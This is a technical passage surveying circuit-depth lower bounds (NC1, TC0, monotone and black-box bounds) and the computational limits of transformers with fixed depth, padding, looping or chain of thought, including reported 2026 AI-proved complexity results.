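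This follows from a general method for flattening NC1 circuits with small lookup tables. The method cuts the circuit into slices of log log n levels each. With fan-in two, a gate at the top of a slice depends on at most log n wires at the bottom, so a table with n entries can replace the gates between them. Every slice becomes two levels of gates with unbounded fan-in, so the depth falls from order log n to order log n / log log n, and the size remains polynomial. For n = 65,536, a slice has 4 levels, each top gate depends on at most 16 wires, and each table has 65,536 entries, so a circuit of 64 levels shrinks to 32.

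If path-finding were in NC1, it would have polynomial-size circuits of depth of order log n / log log n, even for the longest paths. The lower bound for long paths is of the same order, so it is just too weak to rule this out. Raising it to order log n would show that path-finding is outside NC1 and, because path-finding is in NC, that NC1 and NC are different.

Rossman's bound of order log k applies only to very short paths, so it doesn't settle how much depth long paths need. A shallow circuit for short paths can be reused to find long ones, since applying a 16-step circuit five times covers about a million steps. A lower bound for short paths doesn't extend to long ones in the same way, because some other method might find long paths in fewer levels than repeated short searches would take. For circuits without NOT gates, the question is settled. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) recounts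 Karchmer and Wigderson's proof that such circuits, with fan-in two, need depth of order (log n)² for path-finding.

In 2015 Rossman and colleagues noted, as another limit of the known methods, that nobody had found an explicit function for which circuits of depth d need substantially more than 2^(n^(1/(d−1))) gates. For depth three, this means a square root in the exponent. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which lists results by an internal OpenAI model as of October 7, 2026, includes the paper "Beyond the square-root exponent for depth-three circuits". No title in the list concerns separating path-finding from NC1.

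Proofs about circuits of unlimited depth give much smaller bounds. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that size bounds for problems of this kind were only linear until November 2026. An OpenAI model then proved that the number of gates needed to check whether all n items in a list are different is at least about n times a power of log n. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) provides the computer-checked step that extends this bound to fan-in-two circuits.

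## Depth lower bounds for general circuits

Chen and colleagues' lower bound for paths applies to circuits with few levels and no majority gates. For fan-in-two circuits with no limit on depth, theorists have proved that nearly every function needs a very deep circuit, but they have not proved this for any problem in P.

### Functions that need deep circuits

Nearly all functions of 100 bits need at least 97 levels, not counting NOT gates. A circuit with 96 levels can be drawn as a tree with at most 2^96 places where an input enters. Each input is one of 200 values (a bit or its negation), and each gate is an AND or an OR. There are fewer than 2^(2^99.2) such trees, but 2^(2^100) functions of 100 bits. A lookup table takes 107 levels, so no circuit for a typical function is much shallower than a lookup table.

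This argument doesn't identify any specific function that needs so much depth. A typical function of 100 bits has no description much shorter than its truth table, whereas planning problems have short descriptions. To show that planning needs depth, theorists need a lower bound for an explicit problem, meaning one they can define and solve with a reasonable algorithm.

The strongest known depth lower bound for an explicit function is (3 − o(1)) log₂ n, where n is the number of input bits and o(1) shrinks toward zero as n grows. For a million input bits, this is about 60 levels. The bound applies to a function Alexander Andreev defined in 1987, which looks up an entry in a table. Suppose the first million input bits are the table and another million are divided into 20 groups. The parity of each group gives one bit of an address, and the function outputs the table entry at that address.

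Håstad proved that setting most of a formula's variables at random shrinks the formula quadratically. If one variable in 1,000 stays free, the formula becomes about a million times smaller. As long as at least one variable in each group stays free, the remaining formula can still look up any address in the table, and for some tables that lookup requires a formula with nearly n places where an input enters. The original formula must therefore have had about n³ such places. Since their number at most doubles with each level, the formula needs about 3 log₂ n levels. The same holds for circuits, because copying every reused gate turns a circuit into a formula of the same depth.

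About 3 log₂ n levels are also enough to compute Andreev's function, so a stronger bound would need a different function. NC1 allows depth up to any constant times log n, so the 3 log₂ n bound doesn't show that any problem is outside NC1. NC1 could still equal P, and then even P-complete planning problems would have circuits of logarithmic depth.

### Majority gates

Less is certain about circuits with majority gates. The best general lower bounds for constant depth are on the number of wires. *TC0 wires* (2026), part of an online list of open problems, gives the record as of August 2026. A majority circuit of depth d needs at least about n^(1 + c^−d) wires to compute the parity of n bits, where c is about 2.41. Ignoring constant factors, the bound for a million bits is 11 million wires at depth 2, 1.2 million at depth 5, and barely more than one wire per input at depth 10.

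A slightly stronger bound would separate TC0 from NC1. Allender and Koucký showed in 2010 that the two classes differ if, for some fixed ε > 0, evaluating formulas requires at least n^(1 + ε) wires at every constant depth. Barrington's problem of composing permutations of five objects illustrates why such a small bound would be enough.

Suppose majority circuits of some constant depth d could compose n permutations with n³ wires. Composing a million permutations directly would take 10^18 wires. But the circuit could work in groups of ten, with 1,000 wires per group. The first round has 100,000 groups and takes 10^8 wires, and later rounds take fewer. Six rounds compose all the permutations with about 1.1 × 10^8 wires in total and a depth of 6d. With n permutations, groups of size n^(1/6) always need six rounds and about n^(4/3) wires. Smaller groups bring the exponent as close to 1 as we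 like, still at constant depth. So if composition needed n^1.01 wires at every constant depth, no polynomial-size TC0 circuits could compute it.

One reason nobody has closed this gap is the natural-proofs barrier, which Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich described in the 1990s. Many lower-bound proofs, including those that use random restrictions, rely on a property that most functions have but functions with small circuits lack. If a fast algorithm can check the property from a function's table of values, it can distinguish random functions from functions with small circuits. Moni Naor and Omer Reingold constructed functions in TC0 that no efficient test can distinguish from random ones, provided certain cryptographic problems are hard. Under the same assumption, no proof that relies on such a quickly checkable property can show that a problem is outside TC0.

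Theorists can prove more about uniform circuits. Allender's *Parting Thoughts and Parting Shots* (2023) notes that any problem complete for PSPACE under very simple reductions needs uniform TC0 circuits of size at least 2^(n^ε) for some ε > 0. STRIPS planning without a limit on plan length should qualify, because its hardness proof just repeats a small set of actions for each cell of a Turing machine's tape. Nobody has proved an equally strong bound for any smaller class, so this result doesn't cover the planning problems in P or NP.

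Without uniformity, nobody has ruled out that every problem in EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, has polynomial-size TC0 circuits. According to *TC0 wires*, another slight improvement, for a different problem, would rule this out. The restriction to uniform circuits may not matter much in practice. Allender suggests, as a heuristic, that a task with non-uniform circuits very likely has uniform ones too. Theorists have several times found non-uniform circuits for a task first and a uniform version later, though the heuristic has at least one proven exception.

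### The algebraic results of 2026

As of early December 2026, NC versus P and TC0 versus NC1 both appear to be open. AI models solved many famous problems in complexity theory that autumn, but none of the theoretical computer science titles in the *OpenAI Math Collection* of October 7 is about either question. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that the release contained 722 manuscripts on 372 major problems, and that the model solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given.

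The proof of VP ≠ VNP in November comes closest in subject, but it concerns arithmetic circuits, which add and multiply numbers instead of combining bits. VP contains the families of polynomials that have polynomial degree and polynomial-size arithmetic circuits. The proof shows that the permanent of an n-by-n matrix, which has the same formula as the determinant but without the minus signs, is not in VP. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) compares two versions of the proof. Anthropic's shows that circuits for the permanent must have size at least 2^(Ω((log n)^(4/3))), and OpenAI's gives a lower bound of 2^(Ω((log n)^(5/4))).

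This implies a depth bound for the permanent, because an arithmetic circuit with D levels of two-input gates has fewer than 2^(D + 1) gates. The permanent therefore needs depth of order at least (log n)^(4/3), which grows faster than log n. But it needs this depth because it has no small circuits. NC versus P is about problems that do have small circuits, and the theorem gives no lower bound on their depth. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) notes that, for polynomials in VP, the 1983 theorem of Valiant, Skyum, Berkowitz and Rackoff already guarantees polynomial-size circuits with depth of order (log n)².

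The theorem doesn't carry over to Boolean circuits either. Its Boolean counterpart would be that polynomial-size circuits of depth (log n)² can't count the solutions of NP problems. Proving this would not separate NC from P, because nobody knows how to count those solutions in polynomial time. The Boolean statement also doesn't follow from VP ≠ VNP, because arithmetic circuits may be much weaker than Boolean ones. In the same post, Fortnow illustrates this with two similar questions. Deciding whether a two-level circuit of AND and OR gates ever outputs 1 is NP-complete when the inputs include negated variables. But it is easy to decide whether a VP circuit computes anything other than zero, because if it does, evaluating it at random points will almost certainly give a nonzero value.

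The other arithmetic results of 2026 have the same limitation. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* includes a lower bound of order n⁴/log n for arithmetic formulas that compute the permanent, which implies a depth lower bound of only about 4 log₂ n. OpenAI's lower bound for matrix multiplication covers only arithmetic circuits. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) notes that no such bound exists for Boolean circuits, so a planner that joins paths with AND and OR gates may need fewer operations. Matrix multiplication also takes only about log n levels, however many gates it needs.

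Fortnow and Aaronson disagree about how soon P ≠ NP might be proved. On Computational Complexity on December 3, Fortnow predicted that he would not live to see a proof, by a person or a machine. He says a proof is difficult because it would have to rule out every possible set of neural network weights, along with every other efficient algorithm. Aaronson wrote a week earlier that he now felt a proof was not far away. Neither prediction is about NC and P, and a proof of P ≠ NP would not by itself separate them.

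### Checking a list for duplicates

OpenAI's lower bound for element distinctness, the problem of checking that all items in a list differ, applies to Boolean circuits. Go Check Yourself states the bound for lists of 2^w words with 2w bits each. For some constant η > 0 and all large enough w, a fan-in-two circuit needs more than (n × w^η − 3n)/4 gates, where n is the total number of bits.

The proof gives no value for η. The bound exceeds n gates only when w^η is more than 7. If η were 0.1, w would have to be more than 280 million, and the list would have more than 2^280,000,000 words. The result matters because it is the first bound of its kind.

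It also doesn't improve the known lower bounds on depth. A circuit with D levels has fewer than 2^(D + 1) gates, so a size slightly above n implies a depth of only slightly more than log₂ n. Andreev's function already needs about three times that depth. Element distinctness can be solved by a shallow circuit, since all pairs of words can be compared at the same time. For 1,024 words of 20 bits, the circuit needs one level to compare individual bits, five to combine the results for each pair and 19 to combine the 523,776 pairs, for a total of 25 levels and about 21 million gates.

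### Circuits without NOT gates

Much stronger depth bounds exist for monotone circuits, which have AND and OR gates but no NOT gates. Planning in a listed environment is a natural problem for them, because adding an action can't make a goal unreachable.

Karchmer and Wigderson obtained their bound of order (log n)² for path-finding in 1988 by relating circuit depth to communication. Alice has an input on which the circuit outputs 1, and Bob has one on which it outputs 0. They must find an input bit that is 1 for Alice and 0 for Bob. They start at the output gate. If it is an OR gate, at least one of the wires entering it carries a 1 for Alice, and she tells Bob which. If it is an AND gate, at least one wire carries a 0 for Bob, and he tells Alice which. They follow that wire to the next gate and repeat, exchanging one bit per level, until they reach an input. So if solving this problem takes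 at least D bits of communication in the worst case, every monotone circuit for path-finding has at least D levels.

For path-finding, Alice has a graph with a path from s to t. Bob has a graph without one, so he can divide the nodes into those he can reach from s and the rest. They look for an edge of Alice's path that leads from the first group to the second. Alice can name the midpoint of her path and Bob can reply which group it is in, which halves the part left to search. In a graph with a million nodes, naming a node takes 20 bits and the reply takes one, so a path of 1,024 steps takes ten rounds of 21 bits, or 210 bits in total. This conversation corresponds to repeated squaring, and Karchmer and Wigderson proved that no conversation can do better by more than a constant factor when paths may be as long as n.

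Ran Raz and Pierre McKenzie separated monotone NC from monotone P in 1999. They used a problem that resembles planning with items that are never used up. Given a list of rules such as "from items 3 and 8, you can make item 12", the problem is to decide whether someone who starts with item 1 can make item n. A sequential algorithm can keep applying rules until no new items appear. If each item needs two items from the level below, making item n may take many levels.

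Their theorem gives a depth lower bound proportional to the number of levels. For any depth D up to some small power of n, there is a function that polynomial-size monotone circuits of depth D can compute, but any monotone circuit for it, whatever its size, needs depth at least a constant fraction of D.

NOT gates can greatly reduce the depth a circuit needs, however. Raz and Wigderson proved that monotone circuits need depth proportional to n to decide whether n workers can be assigned to n jobs so that each worker gets a job they can do. With NOT gates, polynomial-size circuits of depth about (log n)² can solve this problem. Such a circuit fills a matrix with a number for each compatible worker-job pair and 0 for every other pair, then computes the determinant. If no assignment exists, the determinant is 0. If one exists, random numbers almost always make the determinant nonzero, and a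 non-uniform circuit can store numbers that work for every input. The determinant relies on subtraction, which monotone circuits can't imitate. Monotone bounds therefore rule out certain methods of planning but are weak evidence about circuits in general, including neural networks, which can compute negation.

### Functions that a circuit can only query

Long chains of steps also require depth if the circuit can get information about each step only by querying a black box. Suppose the box computes a random function H from 256 bits to 256 bits, and the circuit must apply H 1,000 times in a row to a given starting value. In each round, the circuit can send any number of queries at once, but it can use the answers only in later rounds.

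Each value in the chain is random until the circuit has queried the one before it, so the circuit could skip a round only by guessing a value. Even with 2^100 queries in each of fewer than 1,000 rounds, its chance of ever guessing one is less than one in 10^40. A chain of 1,000 steps therefore takes 1,000 rounds, and in general the depth exactly equals the number of steps. The proof needs no unproven assumption.

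If the values had only 20 bits, the circuit could query all 2^20 of them in a single round and then follow the chain by doubling. The argument therefore needs an environment with too many states to query, much as composition fails when there are too many states to list. It also requires that the circuit learn about the environment only through queries. A planner that knows the rules of its environment can look for shortcuts in them, as the attackers did with MinRoot. The black-box bound applies to an agent that can only try out actions in a simulator, but not to one that has the simulator's code or to a network whose weights already describe how the environment works.

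### Depth in proportion to the number of steps

Even a proof that NC and P differ would not show that a plan needs one circuit level per step. If the depth needed for a k-step plan grew as k^0.1, it would eventually exceed every power of log k, but a plan 1,000 times as long would need only about twice as many levels. The table compares some of these depths, ignoring constant factors.

| Depth | Levels for n = 1,000,000 | Where it comes from |
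|---|---|---|
| 3 log₂ n | 60 | Lower bound for Andreev's function |
| (log₂ n)² | 400 | Lower bound for paths, without NOT gates |
| n/log₂ n | 50,000 | Enough for any circuit of n gates, at exponential size |
| n | 1,000,000 | One level per step |

Anne Condon's theory of strict P-completeness (1994) aims for more precision by considering whether a problem has a polynomial speedup, meaning that a parallel algorithm with polynomially many processors can reduce its running time from T to T^(1 − ε) for some ε > 0. A problem is strictly T(n)-P-complete if the best known parallel algorithm takes time T(n), up to powers of log n, and any polynomial improvement on this would give a polynomial speedup for every problem in P that takes at least linear time.

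Condon's basic example is the circuit value problem for square circuits, which have as many levels as gates per level. A square circuit with n gates has √n levels, so evaluating it level by level takes time √n. The grid for a Turing machine that runs for 1,000 steps is a square circuit of roughly a million gates. If someone could evaluate every such circuit in n^0.4 levels instead of n^0.5, the 1,000 steps would take about 250 levels, and T steps would take about T^0.8.

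The same reasoning applies to predicting the result of a fixed policy in an environment described by variables. The variables can represent the cells of a Turing machine's tape, and each step of the environment can carry out one step of the machine. Uniform polynomial-size circuits that could always predict k steps in k^0.9 levels would then run any k-step computation of the machine in about k^0.9 levels. So if some of these computations have no polynomial speedup, prediction needs a depth almost proportional to the horizon in the worst case. But nobody has proved that such computations exist. Assuming that they do is stronger than assuming NC ≠ P, and it would still allow smaller savings, such as a factor of log k.

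Conjectures about exact rates are riskier than conjectures about broad classes. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI disproved the exponential-time hypothesis, which held that solving 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of clauses with three variables each, takes time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0. The new algorithm has an exponent of order n × log log n/√(log n). If the hidden constant were 1, this would reduce the exponent by only about 3% for a million variables. P ≠ NP could still be true. Aaronson lowered his confidence in it from 97% to 95% after the refutation, then raised it to 96% after the VP ≠ VNP result. A similar surprise about parallel time might save a factor of √(log T), which would refute the claim that depth must be strictly proportional to the number of steps. It would not refute Condon's assumption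 and would fall far short of showing that NC equals P.

### Flattening any computation

In 1976, Michael Paterson and Leslie Valiant proved that any circuit with s gates has an equivalent with depth of order s/log s, whatever problem the circuit solves. Their method cuts the circuit into a lower half, nearer the inputs, and an upper half. If 20 wires cross the cut, the new circuit contains about a million copies of the upper half, one for each possible setting of those wires. All the copies run at the same time as the lower half, and the true values of the 20 wires then select the right copy.

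Selecting one copy takes about as many levels as there are crossing wires, so copying doesn't help if a large share of the wires cross. In that case, the new circuit runs the halves one after the other. The crossing wires belong to neither half, so the two halves together have fewer wires than the whole circuit, which makes each half easier to flatten. Repeating the procedure inside each half gives the bound of s/log s.

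A Turing machine with several tapes that runs for T steps can be converted into a circuit with about T log T gates, so this theorem only gives a depth of about T. In 1985, Patrick Dymond and Martin Tompa used a two-player pebble game to reduce the depth to about T/log T with circuits of exponential size, which is the speedup that Greenlaw and colleagues report.

In 2025, Ryan Williams proved a much larger saving in memory. Any computation that takes T steps on a Turing machine with several tapes can be done in about √(T log T) bits of memory, though it may then take much longer. Ignoring constant factors, this is about 4,500 bits for a million steps, compared with 50,000 under the previous bound of T/log T.

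Reducing a computation's memory doesn't always reduce its circuit depth. The standard way to turn a computation with S bits of memory into a shallow circuit is repeated squaring on the graph of its 2^S possible memory states. Williams's method saves memory by recomputing values many times, so it may run for about 2^S steps. With fan-in two, repeated squaring then takes S rounds of about S levels each, or S² levels. With S = √(T log T), the depth is T log T, or 20 million levels for a million steps, which is worse than taking the steps one at a time. To reach a depth below T/log T this way, the memory would have to fall below √(T/log T), or about 220 bits for a million steps.

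The *OpenAI Math Collection* includes a simulation of one-tape machines in about T^(2/5) space. Squaring this gives a depth of T^(4/5), which is less than T/log T when T is large. But a one-tape machine may need the square of the time a multi-tape machine takes, because its head must travel back and forth. Replacing T with T² gives a depth of T^(8/5), so the simulation doesn't improve the general result either.

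In 1977, Valiant found a different trade-off for circuits with size proportional to n and depth proportional to log n. Any such circuit has an equivalent circuit of depth three and size 2^(O(n/log log n)). The method removes a few wires so that the remaining paths are short. Suppose the circuit has 64 levels, numbered from 0 to 63 in six-digit binary. The wires fall into six groups, according to the leftmost digit in which the level numbers of their two ends differ. The smallest group contains at most a sixth of the wires. After removing that group, we can delete its digit from every level number, and the numbers still increase along every remaining wire. Only 32 different numbers are left, so no path passes through more than 32 levels.

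Repeating this a few times leaves paths so short that each gate depends on only a few inputs and removed wires. The depth-three circuit then covers every possible setting of the removed wires. For each setting, an AND gate combines the checks, each of which is small enough to write as an AND of ORs, so the two levels of ANDs merge into one. An OR gate then outputs 1 if any setting passes all its checks, which makes three levels in total.

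The saving over a lookup table is small. For n = 10,000, the exponent n/log₂ log₂ n is about 2,700, and the constant hidden by the O() may cancel the gain. Valiant's reduction has been more useful as a route to lower bounds. *Depth-3 circuits* (2026) explains that if a function's depth-three circuits need a larger exponent than n/log log n, then its logarithmic-depth circuits need more than a linear number of gates. The best depth-three bound it lists, as of August 2026, is 2^(1.282√n), or only about 2^128 for n = 10,000. In November, OpenAI's element distinctness bound gave a superlinear lower bound for logarithmic-depth circuits by another route, since it applies to fan-in-two circuits of every depth.

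## What a transformer can compute in one forward pass

Theorists have proved little about how deep a general circuit must be to solve problems in P. Transformers are easier to analyze because their layers all have the same form and a trained model has a fixed number of them.

A transformer divides its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer updates all the vectors in two stages. The first stage, attention, adds to each token's vector a weighted sum of vectors computed from the tokens in the text. The second stage passes each vector separately through a small feedforward network. After the last layer, the model uses the last token's vector to choose the next token.

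To find the weights, the layer computes a score for each pair of tokens and makes the weight proportional to e raised to that score. If a token's scores with three others are 5, 0 and 0, the weights are about 0.987, 0.007 and 0.007, so the sum is almost a copy of the first one's vector. If the scores are equal, the sum is an average. An attention unit, called a head, can therefore look up a single token or count over many. A layer usually has several heads.

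A layer handles all tokens at once, so a prompt of 100,000 tokens passes through the same number of layers as a prompt of ten. In an encoder, each token can attend to the whole text. In a decoder, the type used in most large language models, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

### Why a fixed number of layers gives a TC0 circuit

Apart from comparisons, a layer mostly adds, multiplies, divides, and computes exponentials and square roots. Majority circuits can do all of this in constant depth, including adding or multiplying n numbers at once, and they can approximate an exponential by adding the first terms of a power series. Each layer therefore becomes a constant number of circuit levels. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) used this in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* to prove that uniform TC0 circuits can simulate any transformer with a fixed number of layers, as long as its numbers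 have on the order of log n bits for an input of n tokens.

The proof needs some limit on precision, because a number with unlimited digits could store the entire input. *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) shows that a TC0 circuit is still enough even when the length of the numbers grows as any fixed power of n.

Chiang's proof adds up all the terms exactly and rounds once at the end, but real hardware often rounds after each addition, which can give a different result. With two digits of precision, 10 + 0.4 rounds to 10, so adding 0.4 twice leaves 10, although the exact sum, 10.8, rounds to 11. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies transformers that round after every addition. If the numbers have a constant number of bits, these transformers are limited to AC0 and can't compute the parity of long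 inputs. The paper leaves open whether the TC0 bound holds for floating-point numbers with log n bits.

A transformer's width matters much less than its depth. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that a transformer stays in TC0 even if the dimension of its vectors grows as any power of n, provided that an algorithm with logarithmic memory can compute the weights for each n. A single trained network meets this uniformity condition because it uses the same weights for inputs of every length.

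Unless TC0 equals P, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve a P-complete problem in one forward pass on inputs of every length. This limit applies to finding the best policy when every state is listed and actions have random outcomes, and to predicting the result of a fixed policy in an environment described by variables. Such a transformer cannot solve even the path problem unless TC0 contains NL, the class of problems that a nondeterministic machine can solve with logarithmic memory.

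*The Parallelism Tradeoff* also lists STRIPS planning as a problem these transformers can't solve. When plan length is unlimited, this result doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture, because the problem is provably outside uniform NC, which contains uniform TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that all these limits are asymptotic.

TC0 may also overstate what ordinary transformers can do. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) observes that attention compares about n² pairs of tokens, while a TC0 circuit can do n³ or n¹⁰ operations in parallel. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) reports a conjecture that transformers can't solve some problems in TC0.

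### A lower bound that needs no conjecture

*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proves a limit on decoders without assuming that TC0 differs from larger classes. The task is a chain of table lookups. The prompt contains L tables in reverse order of use, then a starting value, then a list of settings. The model must look up the starting value in table 1, look up the result together with the first setting in table 2, and so on. For two tables, the answer is z₂(w₁, z₁(z₀)), where z₀ is the starting value and w₁ is the setting.

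A decoder with L + 1 layers can do L lookups in sequence. The last token copies the starting value in the first layer and does one lookup in each later layer. This works with vectors whose length is a power of log n.

With only L layers, a decoder can't solve the task if

H × d × p ≤ n^(1/2^(4L)),

where H is the number of heads per layer, d is the number of values each head handles, and p is the number of bits per value. The exponent is 1/16 for one layer, 1/256 for two and 1/4,096 for three. For any constant L, the width of an L-layer decoder must therefore grow at least as a small fixed power of n. One more layer removes this requirement.

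In a one-layer transformer, the last token attends to the starting value and the table at the same time, so what it receives from the table can't depend on the starting value. It would need to receive the whole table to be able to answer for every possible starting value. A table with a million 20-bit entries contains 20 million bits, but a layer with 32 heads, 128 values per head and 16 bits per value can deliver at most 65,536 bits. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proved that a single layer can't compose two functions if their domain is large enough.

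For more layers, Chen, Peng and Wu model the transformer as a communication game. Each player holds one part of the prompt, and each layer is one round. In a round, players with later parts send everything they have to players with earlier parts, who send back short replies. The earlier players then forget what they received, because tokens in a decoder can't take in information from later tokens. The tables nearest the start of the prompt are by far the largest, so short replies reveal little about them. The proof goes through the rounds one at a time, keeping a large set of possible tables that would all have produced the same replies. After L rounds, this set still contains two tables that give different answers but that the last player can't tell apart.

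The settings block a shortcut. Without them, a transformer could look up the continuation of every table 1 entry in table 2, which comes earlier in the prompt, while doing the same for table 3 entries in table 4. The number of lookups covered would then double with each layer. Because the settings come at the end of the prompt, a decoder can't use them when it processes the table entries, so it can't determine at those positions which continuation to look up.

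The bound does not apply to an encoder, which needs only on the order of log L layers because its table entries can attend to the settings. A decoder could use the same method if the settings came at the front of the prompt. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that a decoder can also simulate an encoder if blank tokens follow the prompt. For an encoder with ten layers and a prompt of n tokens, the decoder needs ten layers and 10n blanks. Each block of n blanks computes one encoder layer by attending to the entire previous block. The bound therefore applies to a planner that receives a crucial detail last and has to answer immediately.

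The theorem is also far too weak to limit a real model. Even for a decoder with one head, one value per head and log₂ n bits per value, the two-layer condition holds only for prompts of about 2^2,950 tokens or more. It also covers only values of L up to roughly log log n, which is about 4 for a million tokens.

Later papers extend the result to other architectures. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) considers models that mix full attention with linear attention, which takes less compute and compresses the earlier text into a fixed-size summary. Two layers of full attention are not enough for the three-table task, even with 2^27 layers of linear attention after each. *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (2026) has a similar bound for state-space models. It cautions that the bound carries over to another task only if function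 composition can be translated into that task without using more resources or changing the order of the input, so the bound does not apply to a task just because it is a chain of steps.

### Following k hops in about log k layers

Transformers can follow some long chains in very few layers. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) studies a task in which each hop goes to the most recent earlier copy of the current token and then moves one place to the right. The string d c b d a b c a ends in a. The previous a is followed by b, so the first hop leads to that b. The previous b is followed by d, so the second hop leads to that d, and the third leads to c.

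They proved that a decoder with one head per layer can follow k hops in ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers. Two layers are enough for the first hop, and each further layer doubles the distance. By this formula, 6 layers are enough for 16 hops and 11 for 1,000. Some settings of the table task block doubling, but this task has no equivalent settings because the text before each position determines where that position leads.

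To show that fewer layers would not be enough, Sanford and colleagues relate transformers to massively parallel computation, in which many machines with limited memory exchange messages in rounds. A layer and a round can each simulate the other, up to constant factors. Researchers in that field commonly conjecture that distinguishing one ring of N nodes from two rings of N/2 nodes takes on the order of log N rounds. If the conjecture holds, transformers whose width is well below k need on the order of log k layers for k hops.

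Small transformers learned this method in training. On 100-token inputs with up to 16 hops, four-layer models handled up to 4 hops, five-layer models handled 8, and six-layer models handled 16. Their attention patterns also resembled the intermediate pointers in the proof.

But training doesn't always produce a model that uses doubling. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) trained a model that repeats the same layers to decide whether a path connects two nodes of a graph. The model needed at least one repetition per hop, and with one repetition too few its accuracy fell to chance. Training used examples with one to five hops and gave the model five to eight repetitions, so it could succeed without learning to double.

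### Two ways to count 60 layers

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* describes a transformer that solves the path problem for graphs of n nodes in 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers. The input has one token for each pair of nodes, followed by n³ blank tokens, one for each combination of start, midpoint and end. Each pair of layers then does one round of repeated squaring.

A planner with 60 layers can look ahead 60 hops if it takes one hop per layer. If every two layers double the distance, it can in principle look ahead 2^30 hops, or about a billion.

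| How the model uses 60 layers | How far it reaches | Blank tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One hop per layer | 60 hops | None |
| One doubling per two layers | 2^30 hops | n³ for n nodes |
| The same, after 18 layers of other work | Any path among 2^21 nodes | About 9 × 10^18 |
| Doubling along a chain without choices | Nearly 2^59 hops | None |

The number of blank tokens limits the size of the graph long before the number of layers does. A context of a million tokens has room for a graph of only 99 nodes, which needs 32 layers. For undirected graphs, Sanford and colleagues avoid the blank tokens by listing only the edges that exist. Their transformer finds which nodes are connected in a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the longest distance between connected nodes. Its width can grow as a very small power of the input length.

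Merrill and Sabharwal also tested how depth helps transformers compose even permutations of five objects. They trained models on 100 million sequences and measured how many permutations each could compose with at least 95% accuracy. At a width of 512, doubling the number of permutations took 4.8 more layers, close to the four per doubling in their best construction. By their fitted formulas, a model with 24 layers can compose about 310 permutations. With six layers, each doubling of the width added only about seven permutations, so reaching 310 would take a width of roughly 2^49. That figure is an extrapolation far beyond the widths they tested (128 to 1,024), but it shows that width was a very poor substitute for depth on this task.

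### Blank tokens and repeated layers

*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* shows that a transformer of fixed depth can solve every problem in TC0 if it is given enough blank tokens. No polynomial number of blanks lets it solve problems outside TC0. The blanks carry no information, but they give the model more places to compute. With n³ blanks, it can assign one to every triple of positions in the text and check a condition on all the triples in parallel. It can then use attention to count how many triples satisfy the condition, and this counting lets it do the work of majority gates.

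To solve more problems, the model needs more depth. A looped transformer gains depth without extra weights by running the same block of layers several times. With polynomially many blanks and on the order of (log n)^d repetitions, it can solve exactly the problems in TC^d, the class of problems solved by polynomial-size majority circuits with depth of the same order. The union of these classes over all d is NC. Such a model can therefore find the best plan in a listed, deterministic environment of any size, but it cannot solve P-complete planning problems unless NC equals P.

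Svete and colleagues found that these results hardly depend on the type of attention or the width of the model, as long as each token has enough bits to store its own position. The results do depend on precision. With a constant number of bits per value, the model can't simulate majority gates and can solve only the problems in AC^d, the corresponding class without those gates.

### Depth from written tokens

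A model can also gain depth by writing tokens, because each forward pass can build on the tokens produced by earlier passes. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer with a constant number of layers can simulate any circuit of T gates by writing T tokens, however deep the circuit is.

The model writes the value of one gate per token. A vector that marks each position in the text also stores the type of the next gate and the positions of its two inputs. Attention fetches the two input values, and the feedforward network applies the gate. The earlier four-gate circuit outputs 1 when at least two of the bits a, b and c are 1. For inputs 1, 0 and 1, the model writes 1 for a OR b, 0 for a AND b, 1 for c AND the first result, and 1 for the final OR.

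This construction is non-uniform, because the position vectors contain the circuit. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) gives a uniform version, in which a transformer simulates t steps of a Turing machine by writing t tokens. It also proves that with polynomially many tokens, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. A model with a fixed number of layers could therefore write out the steps of dynamic programming for a Markov decision process, though it probably can't find the best policy for a large one in a single pass.

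A short chain of thought adds much less. Suppose a model writes 20 yes-or-no tokens before its answer. A circuit can try all 2^20 possible texts in parallel and keep the one in which every token is what the model would have written. Li and colleagues used this argument to show that about log n tokens leave a transformer in TC0, or in AC0 if its precision is constant. About log n layers, by contrast, are enough to find paths in a graph. No real circuit could try every text for a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, though, because there are 10^100 possible texts of 20 tokens.

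Writing one result at a time can also take more steps than necessary. Sanford and colleagues proved that, for a prompt of N tokens, a one-layer transformer needs at least k written tokens to follow k hops unless its width is at least of order N/k⁶, up to logarithmic factors. A deeper model needs about log k layers and no written tokens.

Li and colleagues tested the theory in 2024 by training small transformers on three tasks that seem sequential: composing permutations of five objects, repeatedly squaring a number modulo a prime, and evaluating circuits. Without written steps, accuracy on the permutations mostly stayed near 20%, no better than guessing one of five numbers. Even shallow models did well when they wrote out the steps, and a single layer was enough for repeated squaring. Another group of models learned to predict the intermediate results but could not feed them back in as input.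 These models did worse than the ones that wrote out the steps, especially when they had few layers, so the extra training information doesn't explain the whole gain.

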